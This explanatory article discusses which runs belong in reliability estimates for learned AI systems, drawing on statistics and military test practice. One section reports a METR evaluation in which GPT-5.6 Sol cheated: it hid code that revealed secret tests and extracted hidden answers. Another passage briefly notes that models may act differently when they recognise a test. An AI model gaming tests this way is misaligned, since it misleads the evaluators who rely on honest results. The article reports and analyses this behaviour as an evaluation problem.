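# Should training and development runs count in reliability estimates for learned AI systems?

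## What does a reliability estimate measure, and why does it matter which runs are counted?

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failing, over a stated amount of use and under stated conditions. The word took its modern engineering sense from the US military in the 1940s, when electronic equipment, especially the vacuum tubes in radar sets, kept breaking down. The basic method is to run the system many times, count the failures, and divide by the amount of use. Developers now need such numbers for learned AI systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. These systems include language models, software agents that act through tools, and much of the driving software in autonomous vehicles.

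A learned system has usually run many times before release. It ran during training, as a series of earlier versions, in tests and perhaps in trials with users, and some of those runs failed. The developer wants to know how often the released system will fail. The earlier runs could provide evidence without further testing, but most of them came from a system that differed from the one being released. An estimate that includes them can be several times higher or lower than one that leaves them out.

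### Failure, exposure, profile, configuration

The US Department of Defense's handbook for weapons programmes, *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), defines reliability as the probability that an item performs its intended function for a specified period under the conditions in its mission profile. Pan, Hong and Xie's *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) applies this idea to AI and argues that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and documented evidence.

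A run is one use of the system that can succeed or fail, such as a task, a conversation, a mile driven or a launch. A failure is a run whose outcome breaks a criterion written down beforehand. Different people may choose different criteria. For Pan and colleagues, a model that reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning has failed, while a model that notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a human has succeeded. A customer who only wanted the answer might well count the first run as a success and the second as a failure.

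Exposure is the number of runs, miles or hours over which someone counted failures. A count of failures means very little without it. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo's test cars dropped out of autonomous mode 224 times on California's public roads, and Zoox's did so 58 times. Per thousand miles, however, Pan and colleagues put Waymo's rate at 0.083 and Zoox's at 0.593, about seven times as high. Exposure also matters when someone uses a failure rate to predict future performance. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* runs in a row all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails in 1% of runs has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure.

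The operational profile is the mix of demands that a system receives in use, including how often each occurs. For example, a hypothetical coding assistant might fail on 0.5% of small edits and 8% of large rewrites. If 90% of users' requests are small edits and the rest are large rewrites, it fails on 1.25% of requests. Testers who split their tasks evenly between the two would measure a failure rate of 4.25%. Both figures are correct for their own mix of tasks, but only the first is the failure rate users will see.

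A configuration is the exact set of things that ran together: the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the prompts, the tools, the settings and the safeguards. Pan and colleagues ask for measured results on the exact configuration that goes into use. When a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, they want developers to retest whatever the change affects, because the old evidence may no longer hold. For weapons, the Department of Defense similarly uses "demonstrated reliability" to describe the configuration under test at the end of a test phase, not a future one.

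The word "may" here leaves room to count some runs of earlier versions, though a strict reading would exclude them all. It seems perverse to throw away ten thousand earlier runs because the developer corrected a typing error in a greeting, but reckless to keep them all after the developer retrains the model. Most real changes fall somewhere between these two.

### From training to release

Training produces the model's weights. A program gives the model an example or a task, scores the output, and shifts the weights slightly so that better-scoring outputs become more likely, repeating this a very large number of times. Along the way, developers save copies of the weights, called snapshots or checkpoints. They test some of the snapshots, choose one, and add prompts, tools and safeguards. The release candidate is the frozen configuration that they propose to deploy. Qualification is the formal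 testing used to decide whether to approve the release candidate for use.

Engineers separated these stages long before machine learning. The Reliability Analysis Center, an American organisation that compiled reliability reference works, devotes a chapter to a military standard whose title lists engineering development, qualification and production as separate stages of testing.

A development run is any run that takes place before qualification. There are four main kinds, and they differ a good deal in how closely they resemble deployed use:

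- Training episodes, in which the system attempts a task and the training program changes the weights in response. The exact version that made the attempt may exist for a single step. Training programs also often make the system try random or unusual actions on purpose, so some of its failures are failures that nobody was trying to avoid.
- Tests of snapshots. The weights hold still during the test, but they are rarely the weights that ship, and the prompts and safeguards of the final product may not exist yet.
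- Tests of the release candidate, before the formal ones. Here the configuration matches, provided that nobody changes it afterwards. The tasks are still the testers' choice.
- Trials with users. Real people bring their own tasks, so the mix of demands comes closer to the operational profile. On the other hand, developers tend to keep changing the system while the trial goes on, and people who volunteer for a trial may not behave like later customers.

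### Failure rates, upper bounds and priors

The observed failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs. It works well enough as an estimate when there are many failures. When there are none, the observed rate is zero, which is not a credible estimate because a system that fails once in a thousand runs will usually complete a hundred runs without failing.

Statisticians therefore report an upper bound. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, derives it in two lines. With failure probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Set that chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

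*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The 95% upper bound is the failure probability *p* above which *n* failure-free runs would occur less than 5% of the time. For small *p*, the chance of *n* failure-free runs, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is close to e^(−*np*). Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *np* is about 3 at the bound. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. For 300 failure-free runs, the rule gives 1.0% and the exact formula gives 0.99%.

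*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review drug trials, recommends the rule for samples above 30 and raises two questions about any report of zero events: how thorough were the methods for detecting them, and how many patients did the researchers study, and for how long? Both questions apply to AI with little change. If an automatic checker misses half the failures, a record of zero reported failures is much weaker evidence than the formula implies. The formula also assumes that runs are independent and equally likely to fail, which is far from true of three hundred rewordings of one question.

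Establishing a small failure rate this way takes many runs. A bound of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 runs without a failure, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%. When each run is an agent's attempt at a task that takes several hours, 3,000 new runs may be impractical, so developers look back at the runs they already have.

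To claim a 95% chance that the failure probability is below 1%, an assessor needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for the failure probability before the new results come in, and must update it with those results. A 95% upper bound of 1% does not mean the same thing. Priors from one common family work like imaginary runs added to the real ones. Suppose an assessor expects about 1 failure in 100 runs and gives that expectation the weight of 100 runs. After 300 real runs without a failure, the total is 1 failure in 400 runs, so the expected failure probability falls from 1% to 0.25%. An assessor with no view might use a flat prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This prior works like one imaginary failure and one imaginary success, so the same 300 runs give an expected failure probability of 1/302, or about 0.33%.

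The real data are the same in both cases. Three hundred runs are too few to outweigh the prior, so the prior's source matters. For a learned system, the obvious source is the record of its earlier versions.

### Three versions and three estimates

In a hypothetical example, an agent handles refund requests for a shop. A run is one request, and it fails if the agent pays out money that the shop's policy does not allow or refuses money that the policy does allow. The developers test version A, find faults, retrain it into version B, find more faults, and produce version C. They freeze C and propose to release it. The last two rows of the table show the effect of combining all the runs.

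| Runs counted | Runs | Failures | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 400 | 20 | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| Version B | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Version C | 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| All three, every failure kept | 1,300 | 26 | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| All three, failures struck out as "fixed" | 1,300 | 0 | 0% | 0.23% |

Pooling all the runs gives 26 failures in 1,300, or 2.0%. That is a fair estimate for the average run in the project's history but a poor one for C. If C failed 2% of the time, it would have had about 1 chance in 430 of getting through 300 requests without a failure. Most of the pooled failures came from version A, which nobody is going to release.

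Version C's runs alone give an upper bound of about 1.0% on its failure rate. This is the safest of the three estimates because every run came from the system being considered for release. It is also rather weak, because version B failed in 1% of its runs, and C's lack of failures is only just enough to count against the possibility that C is no better than B.

The figure of 0.23% is unsound because it counts the runs of versions A and B but leaves out the failures those runs produced. Developers may find this natural, reasoning that the failures no longer apply because the team found and removed their causes. But suppose the team had run version A 10,400 times instead of 400 and seen about 520 failures. Leaving those failures out as well would lower the bound to about 0.027%, so the extra runs of the worst version would make the product look almost ten times safer.

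Repairs often work only in part. The Department of Defense warns that a corrective action rarely eliminates a failure mode's entire failure rate, and a repair that cuts the rate by 70% leaves 30% of it in place. Retraining a learned system to fix one fault may also introduce another.

Even if every repair works and has no side effects, the arithmetic is still wrong. Imagine a different system with 5,000 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100,000 runs, so that the system fails 5% of the time. In 400 runs it fails about 20 times, almost certainly from 20 different faults, and the team permanently repairs all 20. The system still has 4,980 faults and a failure rate of 4.98%, but the strike-out method would report 400 clean runs and an upper bound of 0.75% on the failure rate. The method gives the wrong answer because the team repairs and strikes out every failure it sees, so the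 count would be zero whatever happened in the test.

### A real case: GPT-5.6 Sol

Even with a single model, the treatment of a minority of runs can decide the result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR summarises a model's performance on software tasks as a 50% time horizon. This is how long humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026), not how long the model can keep working.

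GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated in the same agent set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

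METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those runs raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its task set. The estimate for the same model therefore varied more than twentyfold depending only on how METR counted the cheating runs.

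Discarding the disputed runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. When runs drop out for a reason connected with their difficulty, the remaining runs no longer represent the same mix of tasks, so discarding the disputed runs was not a neutral choice here. It does at least remove the exposure together with the outcomes, which the strike-out method does not do.

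Which figure is right depends on what somebody wants to know. An employer who wants the task done as assigned should treat a stolen answer as a failure, and 11.3 hours is the figure to look at. Someone who worries about what the model could do at its best has less reason to, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR itself regards none of the three as a robust measurement, and it points out that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats. A time horizon also measures capability and not a failure rate in deployment, so the case is a parallel to the refund agent and no more than that. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

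### Exclude, pool, discount or model the trend

An assessor who has a record like that of versions A, B and C can do four defensible things with the older runs.

Excluding the training and development runs leaves the 300 runs of C. The assessor then doesn't need to assume anything about how C relates to its predecessors, but must accept a loose bound or do more testing.

Pooling means combining runs from different sources as if they had the same failure probability. It yields the most data, and it is right if the versions and tasks are alike in the respects that matter, but for A, B and C they are not. The Department of Defense tells analysts to check for differences in test conditions or system configurations before they aggregate data.

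Discounting lies between excluding the older runs and pooling them with the new ones. The assessor includes the older runs in the prior but gives each of them less than full weight. Suppose each run of A and B counts as a tenth of a run. Their 26 failures in 1,000 runs then count as 2.6 in 100. Combined with a flat prior and C's failure-free record, this gives an expected failure probability of about 0.9%, compared with 2.1% at full weight (pooling) and 0.33% at zero weight (excluding). The proper weight can't be determined from the data in this example, so the assessor has to justify one tenth using what they know about the change from B to C.

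Modelling the trend uses the older runs as evidence of how fast the system is improving. The failure rate fell from 5% in A to 1% in B. If the next round of repairs brought another fivefold drop, C would fail in about 0.2% of runs. C's record of 300 runs without a failure is consistent with that guess, but also with much higher failure rates. A system that fails in 0.2% of runs has a 55% chance of completing 300 without a failure, and one that fails in 0.9% still has about a 7% chance. The trend is also very uncertain because it is based on only two failure rates.

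When repairs lower a system's failure rate, engineers call the improvement reliability growth, and they have fitted statistical models to it for decades. Pan and colleagues propose treating retraining as a kind of repair, so that the same models would apply to AI. These models rely on old runs more heavily than any other approach does, but they don't justify deleting old failures. The Department of Defense lists the use of all failure data, with "no purging", among the benefits of its own growth-tracking models. Early failures have to stay in the data because the decline in the failure rate can't be measured without them.

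## When do development runs and deployed use belong to the same population?

The three versions of the refund agent clearly did not form one population with a single failure probability, because version A failed in 5% of its runs and version C in none. Failure counts alone are rarely enough to show this. A version that fails in 0.1% of runs has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, and one that fails in 0.3% has a 41% chance, so both could easily have no failures. An assessor deciding whether to pool runs therefore has to consider how they were produced as well as their outcomes.

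### Exchangeability

Runs are exchangeable when their order and source carry no information about their chance of failure. Formally, the probability of any sequence of results depends only on how many failures it contains. In practice, runs are exchangeable if an assessor could predict the next one just as well after the test records were shuffled and stripped of their dates and version labels. The records of A, B and C fail this test because they would lose their most useful information, which is that most of the failures came from A.

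Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Suppose an assessor thinks that a new agent fails in either 1% or 5% of runs, with even odds. The chance that its first run fails is 3%. If that run fails, the 5% rate becomes more plausible, and the chance that the second run fails rises to 4.3%. For this assessor, the runs are exchangeable because the order of the results doesn't change their joint probability, but they aren't independent because one result changes the forecast for the next.

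The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that the runs in any infinite exchangeable sequence of successes and failures share one unknown failure probability and are independent once that probability is known. An assessor who can't defend exchangeability therefore has no single failure probability to estimate.

### Conditions for pooling

Runs from development and runs in deployed use can share a failure probability if five conditions hold:

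- The same configuration produced both sets of runs.
- The demands followed the same operational profile.
- The assessor applied the same failure criterion. Pan and colleagues warn against pooling the collisions of self-driving cars with their disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) unless an explicit model of severity connects the two.
- The checks caught failures equally well. If testers notice 90% of failures and users report 30%, a system that fails in 1% of runs will show a rate of 0.9% in testing and 0.3% in use.
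- Nobody chose which runs to include by looking at their outcomes. A system that fails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. A team that runs five such batches has about a 22% chance of getting at least one clean batch to show the assessor.

Training episodes fail most of these conditions. Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at tasks with a reward. Suppose a training run makes 1,000 updates and collects 64 episodes before each one. The log holds 64,000 episodes, but no single set of weights produced more than 64 of them. If the last 64 all succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would still be 4.6%, and it would apply to the weights just before the final update, since the final weights produced no episodes.

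Exploration also makes development runs differ from deployed use. If the program replaces 5% of actions with random ones, an episode of 20 actions has a 64% chance of containing at least one random action. The tasks may be artificial, and developers tend to pick them for what the system can learn rather than how often users will ask for them. The reward may also measure something other than the failure criterion.

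Runs of a single snapshot may well be exchangeable with one another, but they are exchangeable with runs of the released system only if that exact configuration is released. When a team picks the snapshot with the best score, that score partly reflects good luck as well as quality.

Whether a test run belongs to the same population as deployed use also depends on the test's purpose. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) separate debug testing, which tries to expose as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which tries to estimate how often failures will happen. Much of the testing during development is debug testing. One common kind searches for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples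 for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) object that such searches ignore the operational profile (how likely each input is in use) and may direct testing effort at inputs that users will almost never send. If attackers break a system in 200 of 1,000 attempts, its developers learn a lot about its faults, but they can't conclude that it fails 20% of the time in deployed use.

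Runs of the release candidate from before formal testing can be pooled with later ones if the candidate is unchanged, the demands match and every run counts. A run made the day before formal testing then provides as much evidence as one made the day after. Version C has 300 clean runs from before qualification. Another 700 clean runs in qualification would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.43% by themselves and 0.30% when pooled with the earlier runs. However, if any failure would have sent C back for retraining, any candidate that reached qualification would have had a clean record. The assessor therefore needs to know how many earlier candidates failed the same screening.

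Trials with users often fail the first condition, because developers keep changing the system, and failure detection is usually worse than in tests. Road tests of self-driving cars also miss failures because, as Pan and colleagues point out, disengagement records leave out hazardous behaviour that didn't lead to a takeover.

### Correcting for a different mix of demands

A mismatch in demands is the easiest of these problems to repair. Runs that are not exchangeable as a whole may be exchangeable within each type of case. The assessor can then estimate a failure rate for each type and weight it by that type's share of use, as with the coding assistant's small edits and large rewrites:

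*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

Here *p*ᵢ is the failure rate on type *i* and *w*ᵢ is its share of use. Suppose testers run 1,000 hard cases with 40 failures and 1,000 easy cases with 1 failure. The rates are 4% and 0.1%, and the pooled rate is 2.05%. If 5% of real demands are hard, the failure rate in use is 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.295%, about a seventh of the pooled figure.

The standard error of the corrected estimate is about 0.1 percentage points. Roughly nine tenths of its variance comes from the easy cases, because they make up most of the use and their failure rate is estimated from a single failure. Testers who want a more precise estimate should therefore run more easy cases, even though most faults turn up in the hard ones.

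Reweighting requires knowing how often each type of case occurs in real use. If 15% of real demands are hard instead of 5%, the failure rate is 0.685%, more than twice the estimate. Reweighting also can't account for a type of case that nobody tested. If 1% of requests are in a language the testers never tried, the system might fail on all of them, and the overall failure rate could be as high as 1.3%.

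Behaviour within a type can also change. Real hard cases may be harder than the testers' hard cases, and if the system failed on 10% of them, the overall failure rate would be about 0.6%. The same problem arises if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Retraining can change the failure rate on every type, so reweighting old runs to the right profile still gives an estimate for the old version.

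### Weighting by use in classifiers

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply this weighted sum to classifiers, using thousands of small regions of input instead of a few types of case. They first measure how close inputs with different correct labels can be. They then divide the space of inputs into cells smaller than that distance, so that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. They use a data set to estimate how often inputs will fall in each cell during use. Finally, they measure the classifier's error rate on random inputs from each cell and add up these rates, weighting each by how often inputs will fall in that cell.

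Some cells contain no recorded data, so their correct label is unknown. The method labels them by majority vote among the classifier's own predictions. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method will count its errors as successes. Where a cell contains data with conflicting labels, the method cautiously assumes that the classifier always fails there.

In their main example, a classifier sorted points on a square into two classes, and the method divided the square into 62,500 cells. The average error rate over the cells was 0.30%. Weighting the cells by use raised the average to 0.49%, because the errors clustered near the boundary between the classes, where the data were also densest.

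But the classifier's error on ordinary test points was 1.8%. The method assumes that its data come from the same distribution as use. If those test points did, 1.8% was already a fair estimate of the same quantity, and the much lower figure needs explaining. The vote in empty cells would lower the estimate. The published 97.5% upper bound, 0.4899%, also looks too low. It matches the paper's formula only if the numbers listed as variances are standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.

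For images, by contrast, the weighted estimates were higher than the test error. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the test error was 2.4% and the weighted estimate 3.7%. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, they were 8.5% and 23.4%. There were too many cells to test, so the researchers compressed the images, tested only the most-used cells, and gave no variance for the result. They also treated all small distortions within a region as equally likely. Real photographs vary in lighting and angle, so the 23.4% may partly reflect noise that users would rarely produce.

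Development data supply this method with correct labels, but they supply frequencies only if they represent deployed use. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that training data usually don't, because developers balance the data across categories so that the model learns every one. They instead estimate the frequencies from operational records, which are much easier to collect because they need no labels.

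### Weighting by use in language models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the operational profile to language models. Its method, HIP-LLM, estimates the probability that a model will complete a given number of future tasks, drawn from a stated mix, without a failure.

The method groups sets of tasks into domains. Each set has its own success probability, but sets in the same domain share a prior, which the method learns about from all of them. The fewer runs a set has, the more its estimate depends on results from the other sets in its domain, which statisticians call partial pooling. The method assumes that the assessor has no reason in advance to rank one set above another, but not that runs in different sets are exchangeable. The assessor gives ranges for the prior's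 settings instead of exact values, and the method reports the resulting range of conclusions.

The researchers tested four models on two sets of coding problems (MBPP and DS-1000) and two sets of reading questions (BoolQ and RACE-H). GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the BoolQ questions correctly but only 55.2% of those in RACE-H. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. Multiplying these scores by three possible task mixes gives the following success rates:

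| Share of RACE-H questions in use | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

The two models look almost equally reliable when few of the questions come from RACE-H, but GPT-4o fails more than two and a half times as often as the other model when many do. A single success rate therefore describes GPT-4o on reading questions only if the mix of tasks is reported with it.

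The figures for individual models deserve some caution. GPT-4o scored 55% on the RACE-H questions while the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82%, which suggests a fault in the scoring. The paper also puts every model's chance of success on the next task at roughly 80% to 87%, but its scores and weights imply about 68% for GPT-4o. The weights came from the sizes of the data sets, not from records of use, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that such weights are a stand-in and unsuitable for real deployments.

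They also ran a simulation in which they knew the true success rate, 58.6%, and the true profile. With 1,900 runs, weighting by data-set size gave errors of 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 to 1.2 for weighting by the true profile. With 19,000 runs, weighting by data-set size happened to give the smaller error. The two sets of weights led to similar answers here, so we can't tell from this simulation how much error a badly wrong profile would cause.

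HIP-LLM assumes that the model starts each task in a fresh session with no memory of earlier tasks, as is normal in benchmark tests. This assumption excludes agents that carry memory between tasks, which are among the systems for which new runs are most expensive.

### Runs that fail together

Even when the configuration and the demands match, 300 runs may provide much less evidence than 300 independent ones. Suppose testers write 30 refund requests and reword each of them ten times. If all ten versions of a request always succeed or fail together, the tests amount to 30 independent runs. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 9.5% instead of 1.0%.

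One HIP-LLM experiment shows how strong this effect can be. On 257 MBPP problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 47.1% of the time with one attempt per problem, and 49.4% of the time when it had three attempts and needed only one success. If the three attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 85%. The model evidently could solve some problems and not others, so repeating a problem gave very little information about the rest.

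Field data show dependence too. Pan and colleagues found that Waymo's monthly disengagement counts had about twice the variance that independent events would produce. Its 224 disengagements therefore give an estimate of the rate only about as precise as 110 independent ones would. Changes in routes or the fleet could explain the extra variance, but the counts alone don't show which did.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, asked what happens when an assessor merely doubts that runs are independent. They describe a system with two numbers: *x*, its overall failure probability, and *λ*, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The runs are independent if *λ* equals *x*. If *λ* is larger, failures come in streaks, and so do successes. The chance of *n* successes in a row is

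(1 − *x*)(1 − (1 − *λ*)*x*/(1 − *x*))ⁿ⁻¹

The formula shows how much streaks can matter for version C. If C fails in 1% of runs independently, it has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If half of its failures are followed immediately by another, that chance rises to 22%, and the 95% upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1.0% to about 1.9%. In the extreme case where *λ* = 1, a system that starts with a success never fails afterwards, so 300 successes are no more informative than one.

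Salako and Zhao then proved a theorem about an assessor who has a prior for *x* and puts some probability on dependence, but can't say how strong the dependence is. The theorem gives the lowest confidence the assessor can have, given those beliefs, that the system meets a target failure rate. In their examples the target is 1 failure in 10,000 demands, a figure from the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, and the assessor puts 5% probability on streaks. As failure-free tests accumulate, this worst-case confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. The same fall occurs for any probability of streaks above zero. Suspecting instead that failures and successes tend to alternate has no visible effect on the confidence.

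Comparing two systems explains this seemingly paradoxical fall. An excellent system that fails independently on one in 100,000 demands has only about a 0.005% chance of completing a million without failure. A system that has a 0.02% chance of failing the first demand, and then repeats its first result on every later one, has a 99.98% chance. A million successes are therefore far more probable under the unlikely hypothesis of total dependence than under ordinary good reliability.

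This is a worst case, not a forecast. It arises only if the assessor takes total dependence seriously and gives no weight to the possibility that the software has no faults. Early results by Salako and Zhao suggest that the problem is much milder when the assessor allows for that possibility. In practice, success streaks can arise because the tests are too easy or the checker misses failures. More tests of the same kind fix neither problem, so after a long clean record it makes more sense to vary the tests and audit the checker. The theorem also assumes that the system stays the same, so it can't be applied to the combined record of A, B and C.

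### Does evidence expire when the system changes?

In a September 2026 paper, Pan and colleagues say that evidence expires when the model, the tool chain or the corpus (the documents the system consults) changes. Elsewhere in the paper they give a softer rule, under which evidence remains valid while conditions are "materially unchanged".

Taken literally, the strict rule is unworkable for many ordinary systems. If a help-desk assistant handles 500 requests a day and receives new documents every night, its developers would have to discard their evidence each night. A day without failures would give an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate. The bound could never get lower, so the developers could not support a claim of 0.1% even after years without a failure.

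The softer rule requires some way to decide which changes are material. Changing the format of log files that the model never reads can't alter its answers. Correcting a typo in a greeting could alter them if the greeting is part of the text the model receives, because the correction changes the input in every conversation. Pan and colleagues list fragile prompts among the causes of failure.

Sometimes the design of the system limits how much a change can affect the overall failure rate. Suppose the refund agent's developers write a new prompt for gift cards, which make up 2% of requests, and ordinary code sends only those requests to it. Even if the new prompt always failed, the overall failure rate would rise by no more than 2 percentage points. After 150 clean runs on gift-card requests, the upper bound on their failure rate is 2.0%, which contributes 0.04 percentage points to the overall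 rate. Version C's earlier runs on other requests still count.

Developers can also replay the same requests through the old and new configurations. If the two make the same decision on 3,000 representative requests, the 95% upper bound on the share of requests where they differ is 0.1%, so the new failure rate can exceed the old one by at most 0.1 percentage points. This takes less work than judging 3,000 runs because nobody has to determine the correct answer to each request. It works less well when the model's output is partly random, because the old configuration may then make different decisions when given the same request twice.

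Retraining is different because the same weights handle every request, so a change could affect any of them. The strict rule is reasonable for pooling here because the old runs came from another system, although they may still inform a prior for the new one. Pan and colleagues treat self-modifying systems the same way, and want each lasting update recorded as a new version and requalified. A system that retrains itself every night would then need a new set of tests every day, or a convincing argument about how much one night's training can change.

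## How have weapons and rocket programmes treated developmental tests?

A new military vehicle or radar may go through years of testing, with its design still changing, before the armed forces approve it. The US Department of Defense divides this testing into two kinds. Developmental testing checks a system against its specification and finds faults for the engineers to fix. Operational testing comes later and is usually much shorter. Typical users run production-standard copies in realistic conditions, and the results help the department decide whether to buy the system in quantity.

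Traditionally, the official reliability estimate used only operational data. Anderson (1994), in *Current Issues Concerning Reliability Estimation in Operational Test and Evaluation*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, called combining developmental and operational data "an anathema" to operational testers, who wanted complete independence from the agencies that developed the systems. Their worry is reasonable because developers choose the conditions of their own tests and want the system to pass, so an estimate that includes those tests is not a fully independent check.

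### Short tests and wide intervals

This independence leaves testers short of data. The National Academies' *Combining Information in Practice*, a chapter of a 2004 study of the US Army's Stryker armoured vehicle, gives an example. Suppose a vehicle must average at least 10,000 miles between failures, and its chance of failing in the next mile never changes (an exponential model). To demonstrate this average with 95% confidence, testers need about 30,000 miles without a failure. A vehicle that averages 15,000 miles between failures has only a 13.5% chance of passing, and one that averages 30,000 has a 37% chance. A vehicle would have to average about 285,000 miles to have a 90% chance.

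Anderson describes a more forgiving rule used by the US Navy's operational testers. They ran a system for three times its required mean time between failures and passed it if it failed no more than once. A system that only just met the requirement had a 20% chance of passing, while one with twice the required mean time between failures had a 44% chance of failing the test.

Developmental tests can supply much of the mileage that operational tests lack. In 2003, Stryker vehicles drove about 193,000 miles in developmental testing and 67,000 in operational testing, which lasted two weeks.

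### Why developmental results look better

Developmental tests tend to be easier on a system than operational tests. The National Research Council's *Operational Test and Evaluation* (2015), a chapter of *Reliability Growth*, compares developmental and operational results for 44 Army systems from 1995 to 2004 and concludes that reliability estimates from developmental tests are often too high. Likely causes include highly trained operators who know from a script what will happen next, the absence of enemy forces, and the use of simulations in place of unfinished parts of the system.

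Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues report in *Statistical Methods for Combining Information* that the reliability of vehicles typically drops by 20% to 50% between developmental and operational testing. If reliability means miles between failures, the failure rate is 1.25 to 2 times as high in operational testing. Anderson reports a higher, anecdotal figure of about four times.

Paul Ellner, an Army reliability analyst, gave the Council's workshop the example of a vehicle with a turret. In the developmental test, the vehicle stood still and drew its power from the base, and contractor technicians operated it. The turret accounted for 8% of the failure rate. Weighting the results by the expected pattern of use raised the turret's share to 23.9%. In the operational test, where soldiers drove the vehicle on its own power, the turret's share was 60.4%.

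The ratio of turret failures to all other failures was therefore about 17 times as high in the operational test as in the developmental test. Reweighting explains a factor of 3.6 but not the remaining factor of nearly five, because tests on a parked vehicle don't show how bouncing along a road affects the turret.

### What the National Research Council advised

The 2004 study favoured combining data, with checks. The National Academies recommend that analysts estimate each source's failure rate separately, with its uncertainty, and confirm that the rates are roughly equal before pooling the data. As with the refund agent's versions, this check is weak when data are scarce.

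If the failure rates are clearly different, the ratio between them may still be stable. For example, rough ground and unskilled driving might damage parts twice as often in operational tests as in developmental ones. Engineers can examine the broken parts to see whether sudden shocks or ordinary wear caused the failures. Data from earlier systems can show whether the ratio is similar across programmes. Some claims need no correction. If a Stryker fits inside a C-130 transport plane in a developmental test, it will fit in an operational one.

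By 2015 the Council sounded more cautious, still encouraging attempts to combine the two kinds of data but calling them difficult research problems that analysts had explored in only a few cases. The National Research Council's *Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2015), another chapter of the same book, points out that engineers change the design as they find faults, so analysts may have to correct for changes in the system as well as differences in conditions. The chapter also objects to reporting only a pooled figure when a system fails often in hot conditions and rarely in mild ones.

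The Council's preferred remedy was to make the last developmental test resemble real use, which leaves less to correct afterwards. It also asked analysts to tell decision-makers whether an estimate is a "demonstrated result" from an operational test or an "inferred estimate" from a model. It asked them to show how much each inferred estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

### The Stryker reanalysis

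Dickinson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, applied the 2004 advice to data from the Stryker itself. They studied the infantry carrier and seven variants built on the same chassis. They defined a failure as a system abort, a breakdown serious enough to take the vehicle out of service at once. The Army required an average of at least 1,000 miles between aborts.

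The table shows the miles in each phase, with the number of aborts in brackets. It then gives two estimates of the mean miles between aborts in operational conditions, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Vehicle | Developmental miles | Operational miles | Estimate from operational data only | Estimate from both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry carrier | 61,623 (39) | 29,982 (35) | 857 (616–1,230) | 1,302 (864–1,960) |
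| Antitank missile | 30,086 (17) | 10,334 (12) | 861 (493–1,667) | 1,541 (870–2,649) |
| Engineer squad | 25,095 (35) | 3,771 (13) | 290 (170–545) | 608 (344–1,043) |
| Mortar carrier | 3,702 (7) | 4,521 (4) | 1,130 (441–4,148) | 1,175 (504–2,412) |
| Reconnaissance | 23,742 (11) | 5,374 (2) | 2,687 (743–22,187) | 2,130 (1,038–4,185) |
| Fire support | 24,385 (11) | 2,306 (1) | 2,306 (414–91,082) | 2,114 (994–4,247) |
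| Commander's | 24,160 (11) | 8,494 (1) | 8,494 (1,525–335,495) | 2,664 (1,291–5,346) |
| Medical evacuation | none | 1,967 (0) | at least 657 | 2,529 (751–7,245) |

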